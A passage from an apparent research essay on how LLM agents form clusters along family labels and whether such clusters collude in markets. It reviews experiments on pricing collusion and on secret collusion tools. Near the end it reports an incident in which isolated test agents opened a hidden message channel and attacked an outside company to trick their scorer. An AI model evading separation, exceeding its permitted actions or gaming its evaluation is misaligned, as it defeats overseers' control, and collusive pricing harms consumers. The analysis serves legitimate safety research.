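In the first game, Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader each round. It sends its vote and a short message to two peers of its choice, and in the next round it sees only the messages addressed to it. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds.

In the second game, Exclusion, agents vote to remove one another, and each removal requires about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeds once the number of remaining agents is no larger than the original size of the smallest family. With twelve agents from four equal families, for example, nine agents must be removed.

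The third task is a quiz based on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Agents discuss a question while electing a leader, and the leader's answer counts as the group's.

Agents had no personas or private goals, and the rules gave no reward for favouring one's own family. Del Giudice and colleagues ran each configuration of the games 50 times. Half the configurations had families of equal size, and the others had one larger family, such as a split of 4, 3 and 2. They compared three conditions:

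- **No labels.** Agents saw only names such as "agent_0".
- **True labels.** Each agent learned its own family and saw the family of every other agent next to its name.
- **Shuffled labels.** Every agent carried the name of a family it did not belong to. An agent running on Qwen might learn that it was a Gemma agent, and the others would see it listed as Gemma.

They also repeated the labelled conditions with colours such as teal and coral in place of family names.

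### From votes to clusters

Del Giudice and colleagues turned the record of each game into clusters in four steps:

1. **Build an agreement graph.** The link from agent A to agent B has a weight equal to the share of A's messages after which B voted as A had. If A wrote to B in five rounds and B's next vote matched A's three times, the weight is 0.6. If A never wrote to B, it is zero.
2. **Measure homophily.** Divide the average weight between agents with the same label by the average weight between agents with different labels. This edge density ratio is 1 if labels make no difference.
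3. **Find clusters without looking at the labels.** The Louvain method searches for groups with more agreement inside them than chance would produce. For this step, each link counts the number of matching votes instead of their share.
4. **Compare the clusters with the labels.** Adjusted mutual information (AMI) scores the match. It is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

In a small group, AMI falls quickly when the sorting is imperfect. Suppose there are nine agents, three for each of three labels, and the clusters match the labels exactly. If one Gemma agent and one Qwen agent then swap clusters, AMI drops from 1 to 0.44. So a score near 0.5 can mean that most agents are still clustered with their own label.

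The edge density ratio needs a separate check because it can easily exceed 1 by chance in a group of nine. Del Giudice and colleagues used a permutation test, in which they reshuffled the labels among the agents 1,000 times for each run and recalculated the ratio each time. If nine shuffles give a ratio at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 10/1,001, or about 1%. They combined these p-values across runs and added a second test of the ratio and two tests of whether AMI was above zero. A configuration counted as factional only if it passed all four tests after a correction for multiple testing.

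This graph shows which agents end up on the same side, which is enough to detect a split but not to explain how it came about. Two agents labelled Qwen might each decide independently to vote for a third agent labelled Qwen, and a message between them would then look persuasive even if it had influenced neither.

### The clusters follow the labels

None of the 12 game configurations without labels was factional, while all 24 with true or shuffled family labels were. The table gives the range of average AMI scores across configurations.

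| Labels shown | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True family | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.00–0.05 |
| True family | True family | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Shuffled family | Label shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Shuffled family | True family | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 | 0.07–0.17 |
| Shuffled colours | Colour shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 | Not tested |

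The most informative part of the experiment was shuffling the labels, after which the clusters mostly matched the false labels. If agents had recognised and preferred their own underlying model, the clusters would still have matched the true families. The true families met the criterion in only two configurations of the games, both with nine agents split 4, 3 and 2. With that split, giving every agent a false label forces all members of at least one family to share the same false label, so the two groupings overlap.

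An agent's label could override its underlying model. In one election, an agent running on Qwen but labelled GPT dropped its support for a candidate labelled Qwen. Writing "as a fellow Gpt agent", it explained that backing a Qwen representative "weakens our collective influence".

The reputations of the model families cannot explain the split either, because agents also split by colour label. In Exclusion, shuffled colours matched the clusters even better than family names did. With nine agents in equal groups, AMI was 0.95 for the colours and −0.05 for the true families.

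However, most agreement was still between agents from different families, even though the clusters were easy to detect. In a group of twelve with four equal families, each agent has two peers with its own label and nine with other labels. With true labels, the edge density ratio averaged 2.98 in Exclusion and 1.74 in Leader Election. At those ratios, about 40% of agreement in Exclusion and 28% in Leader Election was between agents with the same label, compared with 18% if labels had made no difference.

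Some of the clustering may come from agents using labels to coordinate. Twelve otherwise similar agents that must agree on whom to remove have little basis for choosing except their labels. In one game of Exclusion, an agent labelled Gemma proposed removing a GPT agent because this would cut the GPT group from three to two. Labels would help the whole group coordinate if everyone used them in the same way, but here agents with different labels had reason to favor different sides.

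### What the split costs

Groups with true labels needed more rounds, wrote more text and succeeded less often than groups without labels. Each pair of numbers in the table shows groups without labels first, then groups with true labels. Tokens are the words and word fragments that models generate, counted in thousands per run.

| Task | Agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
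| Leader Election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
| Quiz | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
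| Quiz | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

The overall fall in success from 96% to 81% is the average of the first five rows, leaving out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was nearly impossible even without labels.

A split hurts the agents in these games because they need broad agreement to succeed. In an election with twelve agents, the winner needs nine votes. If four groups of three each back their own candidate, nobody can win until three of the groups unite behind one candidate.

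Labels might also have lowered success without causing a split, for example by giving agents something extra to discuss. In elections with twelve agents, about 60% of messages named a model family when labels were true, and none did without labels. Shuffled labels provide a partial check. In these elections, they produced weaker clusters than true labels and higher success (96% compared with 86%). In elections with 25 agents, the two kinds of label produced similar clusters and almost the same success. These results suggest that the split itself causes much of the loss of success. In the quiz, however, shuffled labels produced weaker clusters but slightly lower success, which does not fit this pattern.

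In the quiz, the split could also spread wrong answers. One agent running on Qwen had the correct answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, on the grounds that Qwen models are usually reliable. After two Qwen agents sent it the wrong answer, the first agent switched to that answer. The group then elected the agent that the first agent had voted for and got the question wrong.

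Contact with outsiders may not correct such errors. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment with scripted peers, a model adopted a wrong answer 16.7% of the time when seven peers from its own group all gave that answer. Adding a peer from the other group who gave the correct answer raised this to 21.4%, while adding a correct peer from the model's own group made almost no difference. These figures average over groupings by model family, arbitrary groupings, and a division between AI and humans.

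Asking models to reason first removed most of the group effects in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, but Del Giudice and colleagues' agents split even though they often reasoned at length before voting. The results may differ because reasoning can help a model find the right answer to a science problem, but the question of who should lead has no right answer. Even in the quiz, the clusters come from votes for a leader, not from the answers.

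### Is model family a fixed colour?

When the model-family labels were shuffled, agents sorted themselves by label rather than by underlying model. This weakens the comparison with the segregation model, in which colour is permanent and visible to everyone. An agent's underlying model stays the same whoever it deals with, but whoever writes the prompt can change the agent's label by editing a word.

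The agents could not easily have checked whether their labels were correct. When Del Giudice and colleagues asked unlabeled models which family they belonged to, only 35% of answers were right. When given a false label, the models repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%.

Writing style offered a clue to an agent's true model family. Del Giudice and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to its peers' messages. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, by up to about 7% per character, whatever labels the agents carried. But this similarity did not produce clusters when the labels were absent, so the results don't support the idea that families separate by writing style. The messages were short, though, and longer negotiations might reveal more.

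Gemma models in Exclusion and GPT-OSS models in Leader Election were partial exceptions. Even without labels, they gave a higher probability to votes that agents of their own family had cast. This could be because copies of the same model tend to make the same decision in the same situation, even without any preference for one another.

Given these results, the number of unlike links in the segregation model, h(σ), has to count links between AI agents with different visible labels. Shuffling the labels therefore changes which links count as unlike, although the models stay the same. In groups of twelve with equal families and the same sampling settings for every model, the edge density ratio without labels was 0.99 in Leader Election and 1.04 in Exclusion, compared with 1.68 and 2.91 with true labels. Hiding the labels thus brought the preference itself close to zero, whereas the theorems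 take λ as given and require dispersed incentives to outweigh it.

Any visible label that several agents share, such as the name of an employer or a trading platform, could have the same effect as colour. Real agents may carry many such labels at once, and these would often group them differently. Del Giudice and colleagues showed agents one kind of label at a time, so their results don't establish which kind would matter most, or whether competing labels would weaken the split.

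### How far the result reaches

Even in groups of 25 agents, each label covered only three to nine, so the experiment cannot show whether clusters grow with the population, as the √n test for segregation requires. AMI fell as groups got larger, for example from 0.53 to 0.28 in elections with equal families, but the number of families also rose from three to five, so group size may not be the reason. Extrapolating to a market of hundreds would be risky either way, because Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that collective effects among language-model agents change with group size in unexpected, nonlinear ways.

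Agents also had few contacts. An agent in a group of 25 could write to two of its 24 peers per round, and elections with true labels lasted about 11 rounds on average, so many agents never could have written to everyone. Agents might learn more about those outside their family in a market where they can compare dozens of offers, or on a message board that everyone reads.

Del Giudice and colleagues describe the games as having no stakes, because no agent gains from the success of its own family. This is debatable for Leader Election. Agents read that the leader would be the group's only direct channel to humans and would relay human orders to the other agents, so they could reasonably infer that it mattered who led. Exclusion also had a consequence, since agents that lost a vote stopped taking part. But clusters formed in the quiz too, where the instructions gave the leader only the right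 to answer for the group and no special access to humans, so the wording about humans cannot explain the whole effect.

Agents in these games had no private gain at stake, so a market might split along family lines either less or more than these groups did. An agent lost nothing here by backing a peer from its family, and in Chen's experiment group names had much less effect once giving had a cost. But if members of a family could profit by favouring one another, they would have a reason to split that was absent from these games.

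The choice of models also affects how strongly a group splits. Replacing Gemma with Seed-OSS in groups of twelve lowered AMI in Exclusion from about 0.6 to about 0.4, so the split weakened but did not depend on one model family. Del Giudice and colleagues tested only open-weight models small enough to run on a single server with four graphics processors. Some of the strongest closed models in Chen's experiment, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no favouritism based on group names alone, and a group of these models might not split at all.

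### Language models on Schelling's board

Other researchers have placed language models directly in Schelling's model. These simulations are harder to interpret because a programmer or a prompt often makes the agents favour their own kind. In those cases, the resulting clusters show the effects of that preference but are not evidence that language models already have it.

In *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents*, Zomer and De Domenico (2026) compared language-model agents with simple particles that follow formal rules. In the Schelling model, the language-model agents produced distinct patterns when their interactions were local and included a homophilic mechanism. De Domenico adds in his newsletter, *Complexity Thoughts*, that replacing particles with language models did not create new large-scale behaviour by default. Del Giudice and colleagues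 classify the homophily in this work as imposed, so the comparison shows how language models act on a preference for similar agents but leaves open whether they would have that preference if it were not imposed.

In Zomer and De Domenico's second task, groups of language-model agents searched for the best value of a mathematical function. They tended to agree too early and could settle on a poor solution. Changing who communicated with whom reduced the problem but usually slowed the search. Without a visible label to divide them, agents may be more likely to converge on a single view than to split into camps.

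The published prompts in *Observing Micromotives and Macrobehavior of Large Language Models* (Cheng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) show how a preference can enter a simulation. Cheng and colleagues asked models to play a resident from one of two groups, such as young and old or religious and atheist. They told each model how many of its neighbours came from its own group and asked it to rate moving and staying from 0 to 10. An ordinary Schelling simulation with 360 agents on a 20 by 20 board then used these ratings to decide when agents moved.

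The prompt also contained a rule that an agent's satisfaction is higher when many neighbours belong to its own group and lower when many belong to the other. Cheng and colleagues added rules because the models otherwise considered other things, whereas Schelling's agents care only about their neighbours' group. With the rules, the board became segregated. When the researchers only asked whether the agent wanted to move, the answers were erratic and produced no meaningful segregation.

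Cheng and colleagues conclude that widespread reliance on advice from language models would segregate society, even if the models seem unbiased in other tests. But they told the models what to prefer in the prompt, so the simulation mainly shows that the models followed instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined every request to rate neighbourhoods by race, explaining that this could promote discrimination, and its refusal is better evidence of its own tendencies.

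The simulation also supports the earlier point that too much randomness prevents large clusters. The board became highly segregated when GPT-4o's ratings guided every agent, but the share of like neighbours stayed near its starting value of 51% when about 60% of agents decided at random.

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, built the preference into the program. They gave a language model to just one agent in an otherwise standard simulation. The model read descriptions of the agent's neighbours and classified each as similar or different. Ordinary code then moved the agent if fewer than 70% of its neighbours were similar. The language model did not change the course of the simulation. This is a useful check that a model can do the classification, but the fixed rule, rather than the model, determined whether similarity mattered.

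A prompt can suggest a preference without stating an explicit rule. In *Social Context Matters*, an undated working paper, agents on a 15 by 15 board received descriptions of their social group but no required share of similar neighbours. The reported share of like neighbours ranged from 54% when the groups differed in income to 93% when they were liberals and conservatives. However, the political prompt told agents to consider shared values and the political climate, while the income prompt mentioned property values and amenities. The paper also reports that an average of 61.6 agents in the political version had no neighbours from the other group, which is impossible because the board had only 50 agents.

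A researcher can also impose a result by adjusting a simulation until it appears. *Eco3S* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically designs economic simulations, checks the results against the expected trends and revises the design if they do not match. It stops when the trends look plausible or after a set number of attempts, typically ten. This may be useful for modelling a known phenomenon, but clusters produced this way would be weak evidence that agents form them unprompted.

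A fairer test changes one part of the simulation at a time. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for social simulations, lets researchers run the same population in the same environment twice, once with fixed rules and once with a language model making the decisions. Any consistent difference then comes from how the agents decide. But if the model's prompt includes a preference for similar neighbours, this comparison cannot show where the preference came from. Finding its source requires a version without the suspected cause, like the unlabelled groups in Del Giudice and colleagues' experiment.

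## Does a cluster of similar agents collude?

In Del Giudice and colleagues' games, the agents that split along family labels gained nothing from the split, and their groups succeeded less often. In a market, the members of a cluster might profit by keeping prices high. To do this, the sellers must not only be in contact but also earn more together than they would by competing, notice when one of them undercuts the rest, and have some way to make undercutting unprofitable.

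Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, illustrates these conditions with a simulated market. Four sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. If they compete, the price settles at 1.33 and each seller earns 0.08 per round. If they all charge 2.05, which maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.20. But a seller that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each of the others with 0.08. If the market lasted only one round, every seller would have a reason to undercut.

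### How patient the sellers must be

When the market continues, a seller that undercuts now can lose profit later. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) work out when this loss is large enough to deter undercutting between two sellers that respond to any undercutting by competing permanently. The same reasoning applies to four sellers.

Let D be a seller's profit from undercutting, C its profit from colluding and N its profit from competing. Its patience, δ, is the weight it gives to next round's profit relative to this round's. Undercutting gains D − C once. From the next round on, it costs C − N per round, and these losses add up to (C − N) × δ/(1 − δ). The seller has no reason to undercut if the losses are at least as large as the gain, which is true when

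δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

In Lee's market, the patience threshold is (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or 0.54. At a patience of 0.95, a seller that undercuts gains 0.14 now and loses 2.28 later. At 0.3, it loses only 0.05 later, so undercutting is profitable.

The sellers must also notice the undercutting. If they do so only with probability ρ, the expected loss shrinks in proportion and the threshold becomes

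δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

In the same market, it rises to 0.70 if the others notice half the time and to 0.92 if they notice one time in ten.

Neither formula has a term for similarity. Sellers from different families can meet all the conditions if they see one another's prices, and belonging to a single family doesn't guarantee that a cluster will meet them. The threshold determines only whether high prices can last once sellers have reached them, and competing is also stable at any level of patience. Similarity could still help collusion start, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation and so might find it easier to arrive at the same high price.

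### Why two or three sellers may be enough

Lee and Keppo and colleagues use the same demand formula, which also gives the threshold for other numbers of sellers. The table assumes that an undercutting seller picks its most profitable price. With four sellers, that price is about 1.60, which is slightly more profitable than the 1.50 in the example, so the threshold is 0.56 instead of 0.54.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint-monopoly price | One-off gain from undercutting | Loss per round afterwards | Patience needed |
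|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.074 | 0.115 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.154 | 0.120 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.174 | 0.108 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 2.23 | 0.216 | 0.071 | 0.75 |

Undercutting is more tempting when there are more sellers, because there are more rivals to take customers from and each seller's share of the collusive profit is smaller. A group of two or three agents, small enough to survive dispersed incentives, can therefore collude more easily than a large cluster.

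However, a small group gains little if customers can go elsewhere. Suppose only some of the four sellers collude and the others set whatever price is best for them. Under the same demand formula, two colluding sellers would earn 8% more than under competition, three would earn 38% more, and all four would earn 147% more. Three colluding sellers in a market of ten would gain only about 3%. The sellers outside the group do better than those inside it, because they benefit from the higher prices without raising their own as much. When two of the four sellers collude, the other two gain 21%.

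So a small group is most dangerous when it is the whole market for some customers. Homophily among buyers could cause this. If buyers' agents looked only at offers from their own family, and only three sellers had agents of that family, those buyers would have just three sellers to choose from, even in a market with dozens.

### What weakens collusion between pricing agents

Keppo and colleagues tested whether language-model agents behave as the theory predicts. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its own R1 model, so it is debatable which family it belongs to. The agents set prices simultaneously each round and could not message each other. They did not know the demand formula, but normally saw up to 100 past rounds of both sellers' prices, along with their own sales and profits. Each agent also wrote itself a pricing plan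 for later rounds.

The prompt stated how much future profit should count, with a value of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. A run ended when the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues ran each version ten times.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
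| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One agent unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One agent against a fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
| One agent against a Q-learning program that kept learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never |
| 32-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
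| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | Never |

Differences in patience and in access to data both lowered prices, as the theory predicts. Pairing an agent with a program that uses Q-learning, an older method that learns the value of each price by trial and error, had a similar effect. Keppo and colleagues conclude that this pairing "disrupts coordination entirely" because prices never settled, which is a poor test of collusion. Two impatient agents settled at the competitive price, while the agent facing the Q-learning program, which kept learning, ended up with slightly higher market prices than the pair with unequal data. For runs that never settled, the table gives the lowest price in the last round, so the average price was probably somewhat higher.

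The percentages for three, four and five agents understate the price increases. Keppo and colleagues compare all prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but competition among more sellers would lower that price. Measured against the competitive prices in the earlier table, the increases are 46% for three agents, 23% for four and 15% for five. Three agents reached exactly the joint-monopoly price, while five agents kept prices well above the competitive level even though they never settled. The results still support the prediction that collusion weakens beyond three sellers, but it weakens less sharply than the fall from 36% to 3% suggests.

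A likely reason for this weakening is that five agents have trouble arriving at the same price. In the runs with five sellers, the agents' written reasons were mostly about how to avoid being undercut. Lack of patience cannot explain the weakening, because five sellers need a patience of 0.62 to sustain even the joint-monopoly price, and the agents' prompts specified 0.95.

A repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini shows that a high price doesn't prove collusion either. Two patient agents settled at 2.31, 57% above the competitive price but also far above the 1.92 that would have maximised their joint profit. If both charged 2.31, each would earn about 0.24 per round, barely more than the 0.22 they would earn at the competitive price. One patient and one impatient agent settled at an average of 2.00. If both charged that price, each would earn about 0.33, close to the maximum of 0.34. Unequal patience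 lowered the price, as before, but probably raised the sellers' profits.

### Which similarity matters

Unequal model size had almost no effect on the final price. The 32-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models took more than twice as long to settle as two identical models, but still ended up 21% above the competitive price. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady early on, while the smaller one tried different prices and gradually began to follow it. The larger model then charged slightly less than the smaller one.

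Collusion fell the most when agents differed in their goals, their information or their type of algorithm. An agent's owner chooses its goals and information, whatever the model. Two agents from one model family with different time horizons might therefore collude less than two from different families with the same instructions. However, both language models in the size experiment were Qwen models trained in the same way, so the experiment cannot show whether agents from different families collude.

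### Markets with several families

Lee tested this directly with agents built on Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, using each developer's cheapest model with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. In every market, four agents set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and the rest had one copy of each of the four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times.

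The collusion index in the table is 0 if sellers earn what they would by competing and 1 if they earn the joint-monopoly profit. The index and the price are averages over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

| Agents in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
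| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

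Sharing a model was neither necessary nor sufficient for collusion. The most collusive market mixed Gemini and Claude, while four copies of GPT did worse than if they had competed. Across all runs, the average collusion index was 0.40 in single-model markets and 0.31 in mixed ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38).

Mixing did seem to reduce collusion when all four models were present. That market's index was 0.38 below the average of the single-model markets, and half its runs ended near the competitive level. This is the best-supported effect of mixing, although whether it remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons depends on the test. It also combines two changes, because a market with one agent of each kind has more families and fewer copies of the models that collude most.

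The opening prices suggest how similarity can help agents collude. Every Gemini agent in every run started at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, so copies of the same model chose the same high price before they had seen one another act. But in four of the 20 Gemini runs, all four sellers stayed at 3.00, where buyers paid far too much and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

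Even where sellers did profit, they mostly did not punish undercutting as the theory describes. After round 30, Gemini agents cut their price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude agents to 18%. High prices seem to have lasted largely because most agents stopped changing them, which made these agents easy to exploit. In the markets that combined Gemini with DeepSeek, DeepSeek agents charged an average of 1.79 and Gemini agents 1.85. Much of the benefit of Gemini's high prices went to another model family, as DeepSeek's collusion index was 0.87 and Gemini's was 0.59 when measured separately.

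Lee tested how models from different families behave, but not whether they favour their own kind. The prompt labelled the sellers firms A to D, did not reveal which models they were and gave them no choice of partner. The models were also the cheapest available and reasoned little, so stronger models might find better prices or punish undercutting more reliably.

Lee describes a similar result from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a game where two sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Agents with different roles can also collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, at consumers' expense.

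### When agents get an open chance to collude

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a direct way to collude, whereas pricing agents have to discover how to collude on their own. In four-player games, an agent could accept a secret tool, either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints, and choose one other player to share it with. The standard offer stated explicitly that the tool was unfair to the other players. Agents could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

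Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But when the offer described the same tools without mentioning unfairness or fighting the other players, these two accepted between 49% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the tool. Claude had also refused fair tools open to every player, so unfairness may not be why it refused.

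Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small open-weight models play with the tools. In Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff and challenge one another's claims, the partners used the private channel to tell each other their cards and promise not to challenge each other. The partners' average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, while the other players' scores hardly changed.

In Cleanup, players pick apples and must keep a river clean so that more apples grow. After two players gained a private channel, the average score of the other two fell from 5.5 to 0.3. The partners' score did not rise, and may have fallen slightly, from 6.8 to 5.9. This case therefore fits the definition of collusion only if doing better than the other players counts as a benefit.

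All the alliances in these games were between models from different families. A Mistral model teamed up with one of two Llama models or with a Qwen model, and the two Llama models never allied with each other. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner for 97% of the hint tools it accepted. Claude refused every invitation, so almost none of these alliances took effect.

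These choices are weak evidence about homophily. During play, the agents went by human names such as Mike and Lily, and Zeng and Rudzicz varied the wording of the offer but not what agents knew about one another's models. The test with GPT-4.1 also included only one model from each developer, so no agent could have chosen another model from its own family.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines free choice of partners, visible family labels and a reward for colluding, so none directly tests whether agents from the same family form collusive blocs.

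| Study | Agents choose partners | Agents see family labels | Colluding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Giudice and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as model names | No |
| Lee | No | No | Yes |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Yes | Not tested | Yes |

Lee's market could supply the missing combination if each seller's agent could choose which other seller to exchange messages with. Researchers could then compare prices and profits under the three conditions that Del Giudice and colleagues used: no labels, true labels and shuffled labels.

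The largest known case of unplanned coordination between AI agents, the message-board incident mentioned earlier, does not settle the question, because the board had no agents from another developer for comparison. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. All of the roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how to trick the test's scorer. Their instructions did not tell them to work together, although an OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 95% of the agents in the attack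 ran on a single internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR suggests that running on the same or similar models may have helped the agents understand one another's very terse messages.

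## What changes when agents plan, bargain and disguise themselves

The agents in Zhao and Randall's swap process react only to their current neighbours and to whether they are on an incentive site. They have no memory, cannot pay one another and cannot change colour. AI agents can keep notes from one deal to the next, predict what others will do, offer money and lie about what they are. Each of these abilities affects the case for dispersed incentives differently.

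### When moves add up to a single score

The theorems depend on a single score for the whole arrangement, which combines the number of unlike links with the number of poor agents on incentive sites. A similar score sometimes exists when agents move only for their own benefit. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor, 2018) studies agents that want a certain share of their neighbours to be their own colour and swap places only if both gain. Suppose every agent has six neighbours, and a red agent with two red neighbours swaps with a blue agent elsewhere that has one blue neighbour. The red agent then has five red neighbours and the blue agent has four blue ones, so their unlike links fall from nine to three. When all agents have the same number of neighbours, every swap that benefits both agents lowers the number of unlike links. This number cannot fall forever,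 so the swapping eventually stops.

When agents have different numbers of neighbours, the swapping may never stop. Echzell, Friedrich and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Hardness of Strategic Schelling Segregation*, construct a network where agents want more than half their neighbours to share their colour. Only one beneficial swap is available at each step, and after four swaps the colours are back where they started and the cycle repeats.

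Cycles can also occur if agents jump to empty positions instead of swapping. This can happen even on some networks where every position has six neighbours, once agents demand that more than a third of their neighbours share their colour. In one example, an agent moves to join a companion and leaves another agent isolated. The isolated agent then moves too, which recreates the original pattern with the roles exchanged.

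Some agents in an open market have many more partners than others, so cycles could occur there too. If no single score exists, the formula for the long-run probabilities fails, and so does the proof that relies on it. Dispersed incentives might still prevent collusive clusters, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

Chauhan and colleagues also give each agent a favourite position, which is the closest equivalent to an incentive site in these games. Agents first seek enough neighbours of their own colour, and only then try to get near their favourite position. In one example, a content agent swaps into its favourite position and stays content, although the number of unlike links rises by two. Attractive places can therefore mix tolerant agents easily. But no attraction, however strong, would draw these agents to a place where they would be discontent, whereas in the swap model a large enough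 γ can outweigh any λ. Such preferences strengthen the case for dispersed incentives if agents are tolerant and weaken it if they are demanding.

### Individual and collective gain

Moves that raise a single score may not make the agents better off overall, but *Dynamic models of residential segregation* (2009) identifies a case where they do. If a link is worth the same to both agents, a moving agent's partners gain as much in total as the agent does, so collective welfare rises by twice the agent's own gain. The outcome is mixed if links between groups are worth more than the average of links within them, and segregated if those links are worth less.

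Agents that prefer mixing can still segregate when their moves harm others. *Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2009) models a city divided into blocks of flats. In the simplest case, an agent's satisfaction is 1 in a half-full block and almost 0 in a full or nearly empty one. If half the city's flats are occupied, everyone could have a satisfaction of 1, but selfish moves leave some blocks empty and the rest about 71% full, which lowers satisfaction to 0.59.

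This happens because an agent that leaves a half-full block loses little itself but makes the block worse for everyone who stays. They become more likely to leave too, and the block empties. Selfish moves raise a score that differs from total satisfaction. The score is the sum of each agent's satisfaction on arrival when each block is filled one agent at a time. Per flat, it is 0.25 when every block is half full and 0.29 when the agents are crowded together. When there are two colours of agent, and agents care only how many of their own colour live in their block, each block ends up with a single colour.

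Grauwin and colleagues then let agents give some weight to how their moves affect others, as a tax could make them do. The city becomes mixed again once agents give these effects at least a third of their full weight. This strengthens the case for incentives that depend on the effect of each move, but not for incentives attached to fixed places.

Planning can also reduce the crowding. *Forecasts in Schelling's segregation model* (Houy, 2019) simulates a similar city where agents predict how full each block will become by extrapolating recent changes. Average satisfaction rises from about 0.5 with short-sighted agents to 0.92, because agents avoid blocks that are filling up too quickly. However, this works only for a narrow range of settings, and with some longer forecasts the population moves back and forth without settling. Planning might therefore achieve some of what incentives do, but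 it is not reliable enough to replace them.

### Paying a seller to stay

Bargaining makes collusion more expensive to break up. Suppose three sellers each earn 10 a month when they collude and 6 when they compete, and the collusion ends if any of them leaves. A regulator offers one seller a monthly subsidy to leave. Leaving would lose her 4 a month, so any subsidy above 4 is enough if she decides alone.

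But the other two sellers would also lose 4 each if she left, so it would be worth paying her up to 8 between them to stay. If they paid the full 8, she would earn 18 by staying, so the subsidy has to exceed 12.

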